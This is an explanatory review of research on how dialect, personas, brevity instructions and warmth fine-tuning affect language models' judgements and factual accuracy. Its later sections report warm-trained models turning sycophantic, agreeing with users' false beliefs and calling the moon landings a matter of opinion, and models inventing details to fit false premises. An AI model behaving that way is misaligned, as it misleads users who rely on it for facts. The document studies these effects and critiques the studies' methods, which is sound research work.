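*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 reward models score answers in dialect, which the studies of tweets and Wikipedia passages did not. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English. Some rules changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and others changed the spelling to suggest pronunciation.

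They also used 2,365 texts by speakers of the dialect, mostly tweets, with standard English equivalents. In the table, *d* measures how strongly a model prefers the standard version. The last row is a rough calculation that assumes the score differences follow a bell curve.

| | Answers converted by rules | Texts by dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Models that scored standard English higher | 17 | 6 |
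| Models that scored the dialect higher | 0 | 9 |
| No significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of *d* | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Implied share of pairs in which standard English won | 67% to 85% | 26% to 63% |

The results for the converted answers went against the dialect every time, but these answers are poor examples of it. One correct answer to a division problem became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which a reader could misread as involving the number 95. Others contained non-words such as "infermation". A program that estimates how closely a text resembles African American English gave the converted answers an average of 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the texts by speakers. The reward models may have been penalising bad spelling. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) also distinguishes between dialect text derived from standard English and text that speakers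 wrote themselves.

The texts by speakers have a different weakness. They don't respond to a prompt, so the researchers had to leave it blank, and reward models don't normally score tweets without one. In most of these pairs, the standard version was the translation, so any awkwardness from translating would have counted against standard English instead of the dialect. Translating both versions would be fairer, as in the double rewrite that Reber and colleagues used for film reviews.

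Mire and colleagues also measured how often each model scored the better answer higher. Accuracy was about four percentage points lower when the prompt and both answers were in dialect, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. Part of the drop could come from the same preference for standard English rather than from a loss of discernment. In the division problem, the wrong answer was "22.5", which the rules left unchanged. One model chose it over the correct answer, which had been garbled in dialect, although the model had chosen correctly when both were in standard English.

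The reward models gave higher scores to standard English replies even when the user's prompt was in dialect. A developer who trained a chatbot with these scores would teach it not to answer in the user's dialect. Some users might welcome that, since African American English speakers in two earlier studies preferred chatbots that wrote standard English. But the reward models were trained on very little text in the dialect, so their scores are not good evidence of what its speakers want.

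### Right and wrong answers in different languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* tested judges on questions with a known answer, though with languages instead of dialects. The researchers used 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between the correct answer and a wrong one, and were told to ignore the language of the answers.

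When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering. When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges favoured the English one. The researchers measured this as

preference for English = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the wrong answer is in English.

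If a judge were right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, its preference would be 20 points. Because the correct answer switches sides between the two cases, a judge can't get a high preference score just by knowing the answers. This kind of preference makes judges accept wrong answers, so measuring it is much closer to testing judged truth than the work on reward models is. When the question was not in English, however, some judges favoured the answer in the question's language.

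Familiarity could explain the preference, since models are trained on far more English than Yoruba. To test this, the researchers calculated each answer's *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict the words. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the preference was only −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding language to the calculation improved the prediction, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

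Familiarity therefore seems to explain some of the preference but not all of it. It could explain more than the measurements suggest, because a model had rephrased the answers before the researchers measured their perplexity, and nobody checked the rephrasing by hand. Perplexity is also an imperfect way to compare languages, since models split words into more pieces in some languages than in others. A judge may also understand an English answer better, though differences in understanding are less likely to matter between dialects of English, which share most of their vocabulary.

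### Simple language in a game of Werewolf

An experiment with the party game Werewolf found no loss of trust in speakers who used simple language. Two of the game's seven players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had one DeepSeek model play every role over 30 games. They then replayed each day of a game with one player's speech rewritten in a simpler, similar or more elaborate style. For example, one simple version described a player's only real move as an attempt to "shut down" another's information, where the elaborate version used "sole substantive contribution" and "stifle".

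Players rated each other's reliability from 1 to 10. Simple language changed these ratings by 0.01 points more than a neutral paraphrase did, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.03. Li's group concluded that any loss of trust is within ±0.03 points, which is too small to matter.

That conclusion is too strong, because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Ratings moved by 0.62 points on average even when the researchers replayed a day with no rewriting, since the model's responses vary. Suppose that, without rewriting, one player's rating of the speaker would rise by 0.6 points and another's would fall by 0.6. If simple language lowered both final ratings by 0.1, the first would rise by 0.5 and the second would fall by 0.7, and the average size of the change would still be 0.6.

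Something similar may have happened in the same paper's experiment on politeness. Friendly wording had almost no effect on the average size of the changes, but when the researchers looked at direction, they found that it had lowered trust among the villagers by 0.08 points. They did not correct that result for the number of tests they ran, so it may be due to chance, but it shows how the main measure could miss a small loss of trust.

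The players also voted against the speaker slightly more often when the language was simple, by 0.09 votes a day, but the difference was not statistically significant. A large penalty therefore seems unlikely. One reason may be that players had votes and accusations to judge by, whereas the models in the dialect studies had only a tweet or a short passage. The result is weak evidence about dialect, because the rewriting instructions required grammatical English and prohibited imitating an accent.

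### Whether dialect changes judged truth

*Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, 2026) tested how models respond to a user's false claims when the user's register and claimed expertise vary, using a selection of questions from TruthfulQA. Models often treated a formal register as a sign of truth, and some agreed more with users who sounded sophisticated than with users who claimed to be experts. The results also differed between varieties of Spanish and of Portuguese. This suggests that a low-status dialect might make a model less likely to believe a claim, but the main comparison was between registers.

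Such an effect could do the most harm in automated fact-checking. Qazi (2025) found the largest gaps in models' fact-checking performance for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South. Claims from different regions differ in content as well as wording, so models may get more claims wrong from some regions because they know less about those places.

*DIA-HARM* (2026) comes closer to comparing the same claims in different dialects. It uses rules to convert text into 50 English dialects, from Britain, the United States, Africa, the Caribbean and the Asia-Pacific region, and tests whether disinformation detectors trained on standard English still work. But rules can garble a dialect, as they did in the tests of reward models. A detector may also rely on how disinformation is usually written without checking any facts.

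The table shows what each study asked a model to judge.

| Study | What varied | What the model judged |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | African American English | the speaker |
| Bui and colleagues | German dialects | the writer |
| Kondapally and colleagues | African American English | a tweet's intelligence, rudeness and so on |
| Li and colleagues | simple or elaborate language | a player's reliability |
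| Mire and colleagues | African American English | quality of an answer |
| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues | the user's accent | quality of the reply to the user |
| *Fairness or Fluency?* | language | a correct answer against a wrong one |
| Maraia and colleagues | register and claimed expertise | a user's false claim |
| *DIA-HARM* | 50 English dialects | whether a text is disinformation |

There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether dialect affects models' judgements of truth. There is good evidence that several models have been prejudiced against dialect speakers, but this doesn't establish that they rate those speakers' claims as less true. In Italy and Switzerland, people held stereotypes about foreign speakers but did not give those speakers' claims lower truth ratings. Models could behave the same way, especially on questions they can already answer correctly.

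Researchers could easily give model judges the test suggested earlier for human readers, using true and false claims that fluent speakers have put into dialect. They would also have to check that the judge understood the claims. A model that applies the rules of standard English to "Ants don't never sleep" could take it to mean that ants sometimes sleep. If a judge reverses a claim's meaning in this way, a low score would reflect the misreading and not prejudice. Researchers could find such cases by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to translate each sentence into standard English.

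## Persona prompts and the factual error rate

A judge may wrongly reject a correct answer because it is in dialect, but the instruction to write in dialect may also cause the model to make factual errors. To test for this, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without a persona prompt and check the answers against a key. This measures the factual error rate independently of how readers judge the answers.

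The term "persona prompt" covers several kinds of instruction, which could change the error rate for different reasons. For example, a user who wants to know whether ants sleep could tell the model to be an entomologist, to talk like a pirate, or to answer in five words.

A persona prompt tells the model who to be, which encourages it to imitate that persona. Models learn from human writing, and entomologists make fewer mistakes about ants than children do. A model that imitates a child well might therefore make a child's mistakes.

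The second prompt tells the model *how to sound*. Pirates aren't particularly associated with errors about ants, so imitation matters less here. But the model now has to choose words that fit both the pirate style and the facts, and concentrating on the style may make it less accurate.

The third tells the model *how much to say*. A shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong, but it may also leave out a correction or the reasoning that would have led to the right answer.

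Real prompts often mix the three. The Yorkshire farmer who answers in his own dialect has both an identity and a style. Even a prompt that seems to be only about expertise can include an instruction about length, as when it tells a mathematician persona to show "only essential steps".

### Characters who know less than the model

A model playing a small child solved almost as many maths problems as when it played an expert, which suggests that it imitated the personas only weakly. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh et al., 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with sixteen personas on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 71.8% of them as a maths expert and 70.8% as a kindergartener. Its lowest score was 67.5%, with the persona "dumb".

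A second study, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), found a similarly weak effect of education. It tested nine models with personas that ranged from "uneducated" to a graduate-level education. On average, each step up the scale raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points over all five steps. The largest Llama and Gemma models often did better as the persona's education rose, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear pattern.

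Role-play researchers consider it a fault when a model answers a question its character couldn't possibly understand, such as one about modern technology put to someone from the distant past. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this "hallucination". Six models often did it, even though they could choose to abstain. They frequently recognised that the question was beyond the character and then gave the correct answer anyway.

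*FURINA* (2025) reports that models which play roles better also tend to hallucinate more, but it counts any departure from the character as a hallucination. A high hallucination rate in a role-play study therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high factual error rate. *FURINA* also compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model is given a persona.

A model can also state a falsehood in character while its internal states still represent the statement as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters such as Aristotle, who thought the Sun went round the Earth. They used truth probes, formulas that estimate from a model's hidden states whether it represents a statement as true. The prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on the probes' estimates. If that holds generally,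 removing the prompt should usually remove the errors it caused.

### Expert roles on multiple-choice tests

A popular tip for getting better answers from a model is to tell it that it is an expert. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* with 162 roles, from lawyer and ecologist to mother and stranger. They used 2,410 questions in 26 subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models. The latest version of their paper covers nine open models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

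No role significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy, particularly for Llama 3 70B. Prompts that described the audience ("You are talking to a lawyer") did slightly better than prompts that assigned the role to the model.

Choosing the best role for each question afterwards raised accuracy significantly, but chance alone would produce much of this gain because each question had 162 attempts. If each role independently had a 5% chance of turning a particular wrong answer into a right one, at least one of the 162 would almost certainly succeed. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to predict the best role in advance, but these often did no better than picking at random.

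Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They wrote twelve personas in three lengths. The shortest was a label such as "You are a STEM expert", while the longest described the expert's knowledge and habits in about 150 tokens (words or parts of words). On the full MMLU exam of 14,042 questions, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. The longest version thus raised the error rate by almost a fifth, from 28.4% to 33.7%.

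Hu and colleagues report that the drop occurred in all four of the exam's subject groups. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts from its original training. This is the competition described above. A longer persona would interfere more because it gives the model more to follow.

The paper's full results are less clear-cut. This table shows MMLU accuracy for five models. The matched persona is the one assigned to each subject group, and the last column is the average across all twelve personas, most of which are unrelated to the subject.

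| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Expert personas did not change Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy in the two subject groups that had them. It stayed at 68.3% in science and technology and at 63.6% in the humanities. The whole drop came from the remaining two groups, social sciences and "other", for which the researchers had no expert persona and used a description of a helpful assistant instead.

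The figures for Llama 3.1 8B raise a different doubt. Real expert personas did lower its accuracy, for example from 58.9% to 45.1% in science and technology. But in social sciences, where the persona was again the helpful assistant, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Worse recall of facts alone shouldn't push accuracy below that level, so something else probably went wrong.

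The scoring method may be responsible for the drop in accuracy. Each model was shown five solved examples and the question, and its answer was whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability of coming next. A prompt that says the model gives "comprehensive" responses may make it more likely to begin with a sentence than a letter. All four letters would then be unlikely, and comparing their probabilities might no longer reflect the model's knowledge. If the model wrote out its answer instead, a reader might notice no loss of accuracy.

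Hu and colleagues also tested personas on written answers, where they sometimes helped. A model judge gave answers written with a persona higher marks on science questions (up from 7.95 to 8.55 out of 10 for Qwen2.5 7B) and lower marks on coding (down from 7.40 to 6.75). Each category had only ten questions, so neither change is reliable. The marks reflect helpfulness and depth as well as accuracy, and Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured format, which the judge scored higher. The clearest benefit was in safety, where a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

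In one of their examples, the persona does seem to have caused a factual error. Asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36. With the mathematician persona, it claimed that nine outcomes give a total below 3, when only one does. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, though.

### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had nine models write out answers to 21,575 questions in 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The models were small, medium and large versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

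Expert personas did much better here. Depending on the model and the type of expert, they helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, which improved significantly in 37% of the tasks and got significantly worse in none when it played an expert in the specific area of each question. With Gemma 2 27B, very specialised experts hurt performance in 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they helped.

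The researchers also told the model details about itself that should not matter, using twelve names, such as Gustavo, and six favourite colours, such as green. These details had significant effects in 14% to 59% of the tasks. The effects were mostly harmful, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

Those percentages exaggerate the harm of a typical name because the researchers scored each task by the worst name or colour in the set. If names and colours had no effect, and each had an independent 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful, the worst of the twelve names would still look harmful in 1 − 0.975¹² = 26% of tasks, and the worst of the six colours in 14%. Chance could therefore explain the lowest figures, but hardly 59%. A separate analysis that didn't pick out the worst cases also found that names and colours lowered accuracy.

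Imitation is a poor explanation, since people don't generally associate liking green with being bad at algebra. Perhaps any change to a prompt would have had the same effect. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, controlled for this by comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases for all seven models and all five sets of questions, so the content of a persona seems to matter beyond its wording. However, the personas included genders and occupations, which are more meaningful than a favourite colour.

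Some of the largest drops may also reflect scoring errors rather than wrong answers. The researchers used a program that searched each response for an answer in an expected form. If Gustavo is chattier than the plain assistant and phrases his conclusion differently, the program could mark a correct answer wrong.

### Why the studies disagree about experts

The three studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zheng and colleagues found that most roles made no significant difference, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the same for many combinations of expert and task. Their conclusions differ because the first group was looking for an improvement, while the second required only that an expert persona not make performance worse.

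The studies also used different kinds of expert personas. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the clearest gains with personas that another model, Gemma 2 27B, had written for each question. A question about ancient Crete might get an "expert in Minoan civilization". Fixed experts, such as a history expert for every history question, had no significant effect on average. Zheng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used only fixed personas, so they didn't test the kind that worked best.

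A persona written for one question may help for reasons unrelated to expertise. For example, "You are an expert in properties of the ceiling function" contains a hint about which piece of mathematics to use, and when the model answering is small, a larger model writes that hint. Giving the model the topic without the role ("This question is about the ceiling function") would show whether the role adds anything.

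The effect also depended on the subject. Across models, expert personas helped or made no difference in history, but hurt or made no difference in physics and engineering. The average effect over many subjects can therefore be slightly positive or slightly negative, depending on which subjects are included.

Differences between models don't fully explain the different results, because all three studies tested Qwen2.5 7B. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles changed its accuracy significantly. In the main results of Hu and colleagues, whose baseline closely matches this model's, a label of about five tokens lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Zheng and colleagues used enough questions that they would probably have noticed a drop of that size. Their prompts were about equally short, so persona length can't explain the difference either. The most likely remaining causes are the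 helpful-assistant persona and the scoring method.

Users get written answers, so the results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues are probably the better guide for a chatbot. Based on those results, an expert role is usually harmless and occasionally useful. The details developers add to give a chatbot some character are a greater concern.

### Style without an identity

Tests of style alone are harder to interpret, because a style such as a pirate's or Shakespeare's usually suggests a character as well as a way of talking.

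*Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) gives examples of models answering TruthfulQA questions in the style of Shakespeare. The researchers pushed the model's hidden states toward the style, much as Xu and colleagues did with model judges, instead of using a prompt. With two existing methods of this kind, adding the style often made the model give false answers.

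Their own method is meant to keep the two apart. When asked whether Apple computers can get viruses, the model begins with "Verily" and concludes that they can. But the answer also calls Apple computers less vulnerable, then ends by saying they get viruses "just as any other" does. Archaic wording seems to make it easier to lose track of the claim.

This is evidence that a style can interfere with factual accuracy, but weak evidence about prompts. The researchers picked the examples to show that their method was better. Steering also keeps applying the style whatever the sentence is about, whereas a model prompted to sound like Shakespeare can drop the style when a fact requires it.

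Hosking and colleagues used prompts to vary the style of answers. The error rates for simple, complex, assertive and plain answers were close enough that the differences could easily be due to chance, and the prompts may have changed the content of the answers as well as the wording.

A cleaner test would ask a model factual questions with the instruction "Answer like a pirate" and compare its error rate with the rate under an equally long instruction unrelated to style, such as one to use metric units. If the model made more mistakes when answering like a pirate, the presence of an extra instruction would not be enough to explain the difference. Repeating the test with several dialects and kinds of slang would show whether models are less accurate when they use styles that people look down on, or whether those styles only sound less accurate.

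### Brief answers to misleading questions

The best evidence that a simple instruction can raise the error rate comes from instructions about answer length. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) wrote questions based on satirical articles and other unreliable sources in English, French and Spanish. One example is the question of which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the National Rally party wins the elections. A model should point out that no country does, but in the paper's example of a bad answer, the model describes a secret agreement with Italy.

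Some prompts were neutral and others asked for brevity, such as an answer "in a few words". The researchers used several versions of each to reduce the influence of any particular phrase. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false premise, with drops of up to 20%.

| Significantly worse when brief | No significant change |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
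| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Mistral Large and Mistral Small 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 Max |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | DeepSeek V3 (original) |
| Grok 2 | |

Dora (2025), writing for the same team in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, explains that a rebuttal usually takes more words than an answer. The false answer "Italy" is one word, while explaining that the story is satire and that no such plan exists takes a sentence or two. The false answer is therefore a better fit for an instruction to be brief, but the instruction doesn't force a model to give it, since the model could still write "None, that's satire".

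Brevity therefore reduces the number of claims that could be wrong, but it may also remove the correction that a misleading question needs. Which effect is larger depends on what users ask. If, to use invented numbers, brevity raised the error rate on misleading questions from 30% to 50% and lowered it on ordinary ones from 10% to 8%, brief answers would contain more errors overall if more than about 9% of the questions were misleading. Brevity would make a chatbot that answers questions about rumours less accurate, but it might make one that gives opening hours more accurate.

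Le Jeune and colleagues used three model judges, which voted on each answer and received notes explaining the satire. As with any model judge, their error rates may depend on the style of the answer. They might pass a long reply that accepts the premise and adds a vague caution, whereas a one-word answer like "Italy" is plainly wrong. If so, part of the difference between brief and full replies would come from the judges. The researchers checked about 100 of the judges' verdicts by hand for each type of test, but testing for this effect would require checking brief and full replies separately.

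The models that failed here were not simply the most gullible. In another part of the study, users stated false claims with more or less confidence. The three Claude models didn't become significantly more likely to agree when the user sounded sure, yet all three got worse when they had to be brief. (Whether facts about the user change a model's accuracy is a separate question, which Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, study by adding descriptions of the person asking.)

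### Training on checkable answers

Many recent models learn partly by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts a maths or coding problem, a program checks its final answer, and training makes reasoning that led to a correct answer more likely. Because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, this training should discourage any habits of a persona that lead to wrong answers.

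Oh and colleagues explain the idea with a formula. If training includes persona prompts and reaches its theoretical optimum, then for every persona

odds of a correct answer after training = *e*^(1/β) × odds before training,

where β sets how closely the model has to stick to its original behaviour. Suppose the factor *e*^(1/β) is 10 and a model solves a problem 45% of the time as an expert and 30% of the time as a child. After training, it would solve the problem 89% of the time as an expert and 81% as a child. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 8. But the expert's odds are still about 1.9 times the child's, exactly as before, so the persona's influence hasn't gone away. It just matters less when the model is nearly always right.

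To test this, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained one copy with ordinary RLVR and no personas, and another with their own method, PerMix-RLVR, which adds a random persona to every training problem. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 16 personas, none of which appeared in training.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | With random personas |
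|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.8 points | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 17.4 | 15.6 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy problems (coding) | 7.9 | 8.5 | 7.1 |

Ordinary RLVR did little to reduce the gap, and in coding the gap grew slightly. Training with random personas more than halved the gap on the harder maths test, mostly by raising the worst persona's score from 28.6% to 41.0%. Average accuracy was almost the same with both methods. Rewarding correct answers apparently isn't enough to make a model robust to different personas unless it is also trained with them.

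This is a weaker result for ordinary RLVR than the paper's comparison of released models suggests. In that comparison, Oh and colleagues divide the worst persona's accuracy by the best persona's, so a score of 1 means that the choice of persona makes no difference to accuracy. On MATH500, Qwen3 32B scored 0.97, Llama 3.3 70B 0.93 and Gemma 3 27B 0.92. Qwen3 32B was trained with RLVR and the Llama models were not, but Qwen3 32B also differs from them in many other ways.

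The ratio can also be misleading, because the same drop in accuracy lowers it less for a more accurate model. A persona that lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.94 if accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, but 0.89 if it falls from 45% to 40%. A model can also get a high ratio by being similarly inaccurate with every persona. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on written solutions instead, its ratio on MATH500 rose from 0.62 to 0.81, though its average accuracy fell from 42.5% to 34.6%.

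Models that stay accurate when given a persona may be worse at role-play. A model judge compared maths solutions that Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B had written as a kindergartener. It found Llama's more childlike in 50% of the pairs and Qwen's in 33%, and called the rest ties. A company that wants accurate answers from a character may therefore find that the most reliable model plays the character least convincingly. Training with random personas seems to reduce this trade-off, because it also improved Llama's consistency in a separate role-play test.

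All of these tests used maths or code, where a model can work out the answer and check its steps, which it can't do for a factual question such as whether ants sleep. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) suggests that better reasoning doesn't easily improve factual accuracy. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted hallucination little or no better than models about 18 months older. Reasoning models were better than other models at refuting claims that a user stated outright, but they accepted false premises hidden in questions just as often. The three named models are the most recent commercial models named in any of the tests described here, and their developers have since replaced them. The update doesn't repeat the comparison between brief and full answers, so it doesn't show whether the newer models still give worse answers when they have to be brief.

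Users who can't retrain a model can ask it to answer without a persona first, then revise the answer in character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, this reduced the harm from irrelevant persona details, such as names and favourite colours, and kept the benefits of expert personas. Explicitly telling these two models to ignore irrelevant details also helped. Both methods tended to make results worse with smaller models, which sometimes changed correct first answers to wrong ones, so developers using a small model would be safer leaving irrelevant details out of the persona.

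## Training a model to sound warm, and its factual errors

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so any errors it causes can appear in every later conversation, whereas a persona prompt stops working once someone deletes it. Companies have a reason to fine-tune chatbots to be friendly, since millions of people now use them for advice and companionship. A study published in *Nature* in April 2026 found that training models to sound warm makes them less accurate. In October, another group replied that the main cause was the training material, not the warmth.

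### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, selected 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They balanced the selection, which contained 3,667 answers, across six types, such as factual questions, creative writing and refusals. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in the voice of a close, caring friend, with instructions to keep the facts the same. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals to check that the facts had not changed.

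They then fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters agreed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

The researchers took 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and 125 from a fourth set about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They reworded the MedQA questions as questions about a relative. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked against an answer key.

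*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), the university's press release, gives an example. Asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, an original model replied that they were and that the evidence was overwhelming, while a warm model replied that there were many differing opinions.

### From 7 points to "10 to 30"

Training models to sound warm raised their error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Ibrahim and colleagues report an average rise of 7.43 points, but their abstract gives the rise as 10 to 30 points.

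The abstract doesn't specify which results this range covers, but an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), has a breakdown that helps explain it. The table below uses its figures to show how many percentage points warm training added to each model's error rate, averaged over the four sets of questions. In some versions of a question, the user also stated a false belief, said they were feeling sad, or did both.

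| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 14.7 |

On plain questions, only Mistral Small's error rate rose by more than 10 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's hardly rose at all. The range of 10 to 30 fits the larger rises, most of which occurred when the user was sad, mistaken or both. Someone who asks a chatbot a plain trivia question should expect a smaller effect. (The average for plain questions is 6.8 here instead of 7.43, probably because the table gives the small disinformation set as much weight as the others.)

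The press release reported the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", but the range was in percentage points. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, a rise of 10 percentage points brings that to 30, which is 50% more mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that errors rose by about 60% in relative terms, averaged across the four sets, which is more than the press release suggests. That figure is high partly because the original models made few errors on some sets, so a small rise there is a large proportion.

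### When the user is wrong or sad

To test the effect of a false belief, the researchers added a sentence in which the user said they believed a particular wrong answer or doubted the correct one. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The table gives average error rates for the five models, calculated from the 2025 breakdown.

| | Plain question | With a false belief |
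|---|---|---|
| Original models | 18.7% | 23.5% |
| Warm models | 25.4% | 32.1% |

When users expressed a false belief, the error rate rose by about 5 percentage points for the original models and nearly 7 for the warm models. Warm training therefore made the models somewhat more sycophantic, but most of the gap in error rates between the warm and original models was already there when users expressed no belief.

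The study's main figure for false beliefs, an 11-point rise in errors, pools all the questions with a false belief, including those where the user also expressed an emotion, flattered the model or said that a lot was at stake. The matching rise without a false belief is 7.6 points, so the belief accounts for only 3.4 of the 11 points.

Sadness had the largest effect of any context, widening the average gap between warm and original models to 11.9 points, while admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2. Sadness more than doubled the gap for both Llama models and Qwen but reduced it for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. With such varied results from only five models, it is hard to predict how sadness would affect others.

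### General damage, short answers and the grader

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores barely changed, and the only exception they note is Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. GPT-4o also slipped, from 84.3% to 82.2%, slightly more than chance would easily explain. Warm and original models refused harmful requests about equally often.

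Lost knowledge doesn't explain the extra errors well. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell the most, but it made almost no extra errors on plain questions, whereas Mistral Small made the most extra errors and scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after warm training. Llama's lower score may instead reflect trouble with MMLU's multiple-choice format. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple-choice safety tests because warm training makes models worse at following the format.

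Answer length also explains little of the rise in errors. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and longer answers were slightly more accurate, by 0.32 points per 100 characters. This difference in length accounts for about half a point, and adjusting for length lowered the average rise only from 7.43 points to 6.99. The adjustment may be too small, because warm answers use some of their characters for reassurance and so lose more factual content than their length suggests. The grader accepted an answer if any part of it matched the key, so answers with less factual content had fewer chances to be marked correct.

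The grader, GPT-4o, could also have introduced errors, because style can sway model judges. Two of the researchers marked 235 answers by hand. They agreed with each other on 96%, and GPT-4o agreed with one on 90% and with the other on 86%. These figures pool warm and original answers, so GPT-4o may still have graded one style more harshly. It would have to be much harsher on warm answers to produce a rise of 7 points on its own.

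Refusals may have slightly inflated the effect for the Llama models. The analysis excluded refusals, except on disinformation prompts, where it counted them as correct. The original Llama 3.1 70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, and the warm version refused 50. If the warm model got all the extra questions it answered wrong, they would add about 4 points to its error rate on MedQA, or about 1 point to its average across the four sets.

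### The cold control

As the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a colder tone. GPT-4o removed the warmth from the rewritten answers, making them concise, direct and unemotional. The models trained on these answers did about as well as the originals or better. According to the press release, this shows that warmth specifically causes the loss of accuracy.

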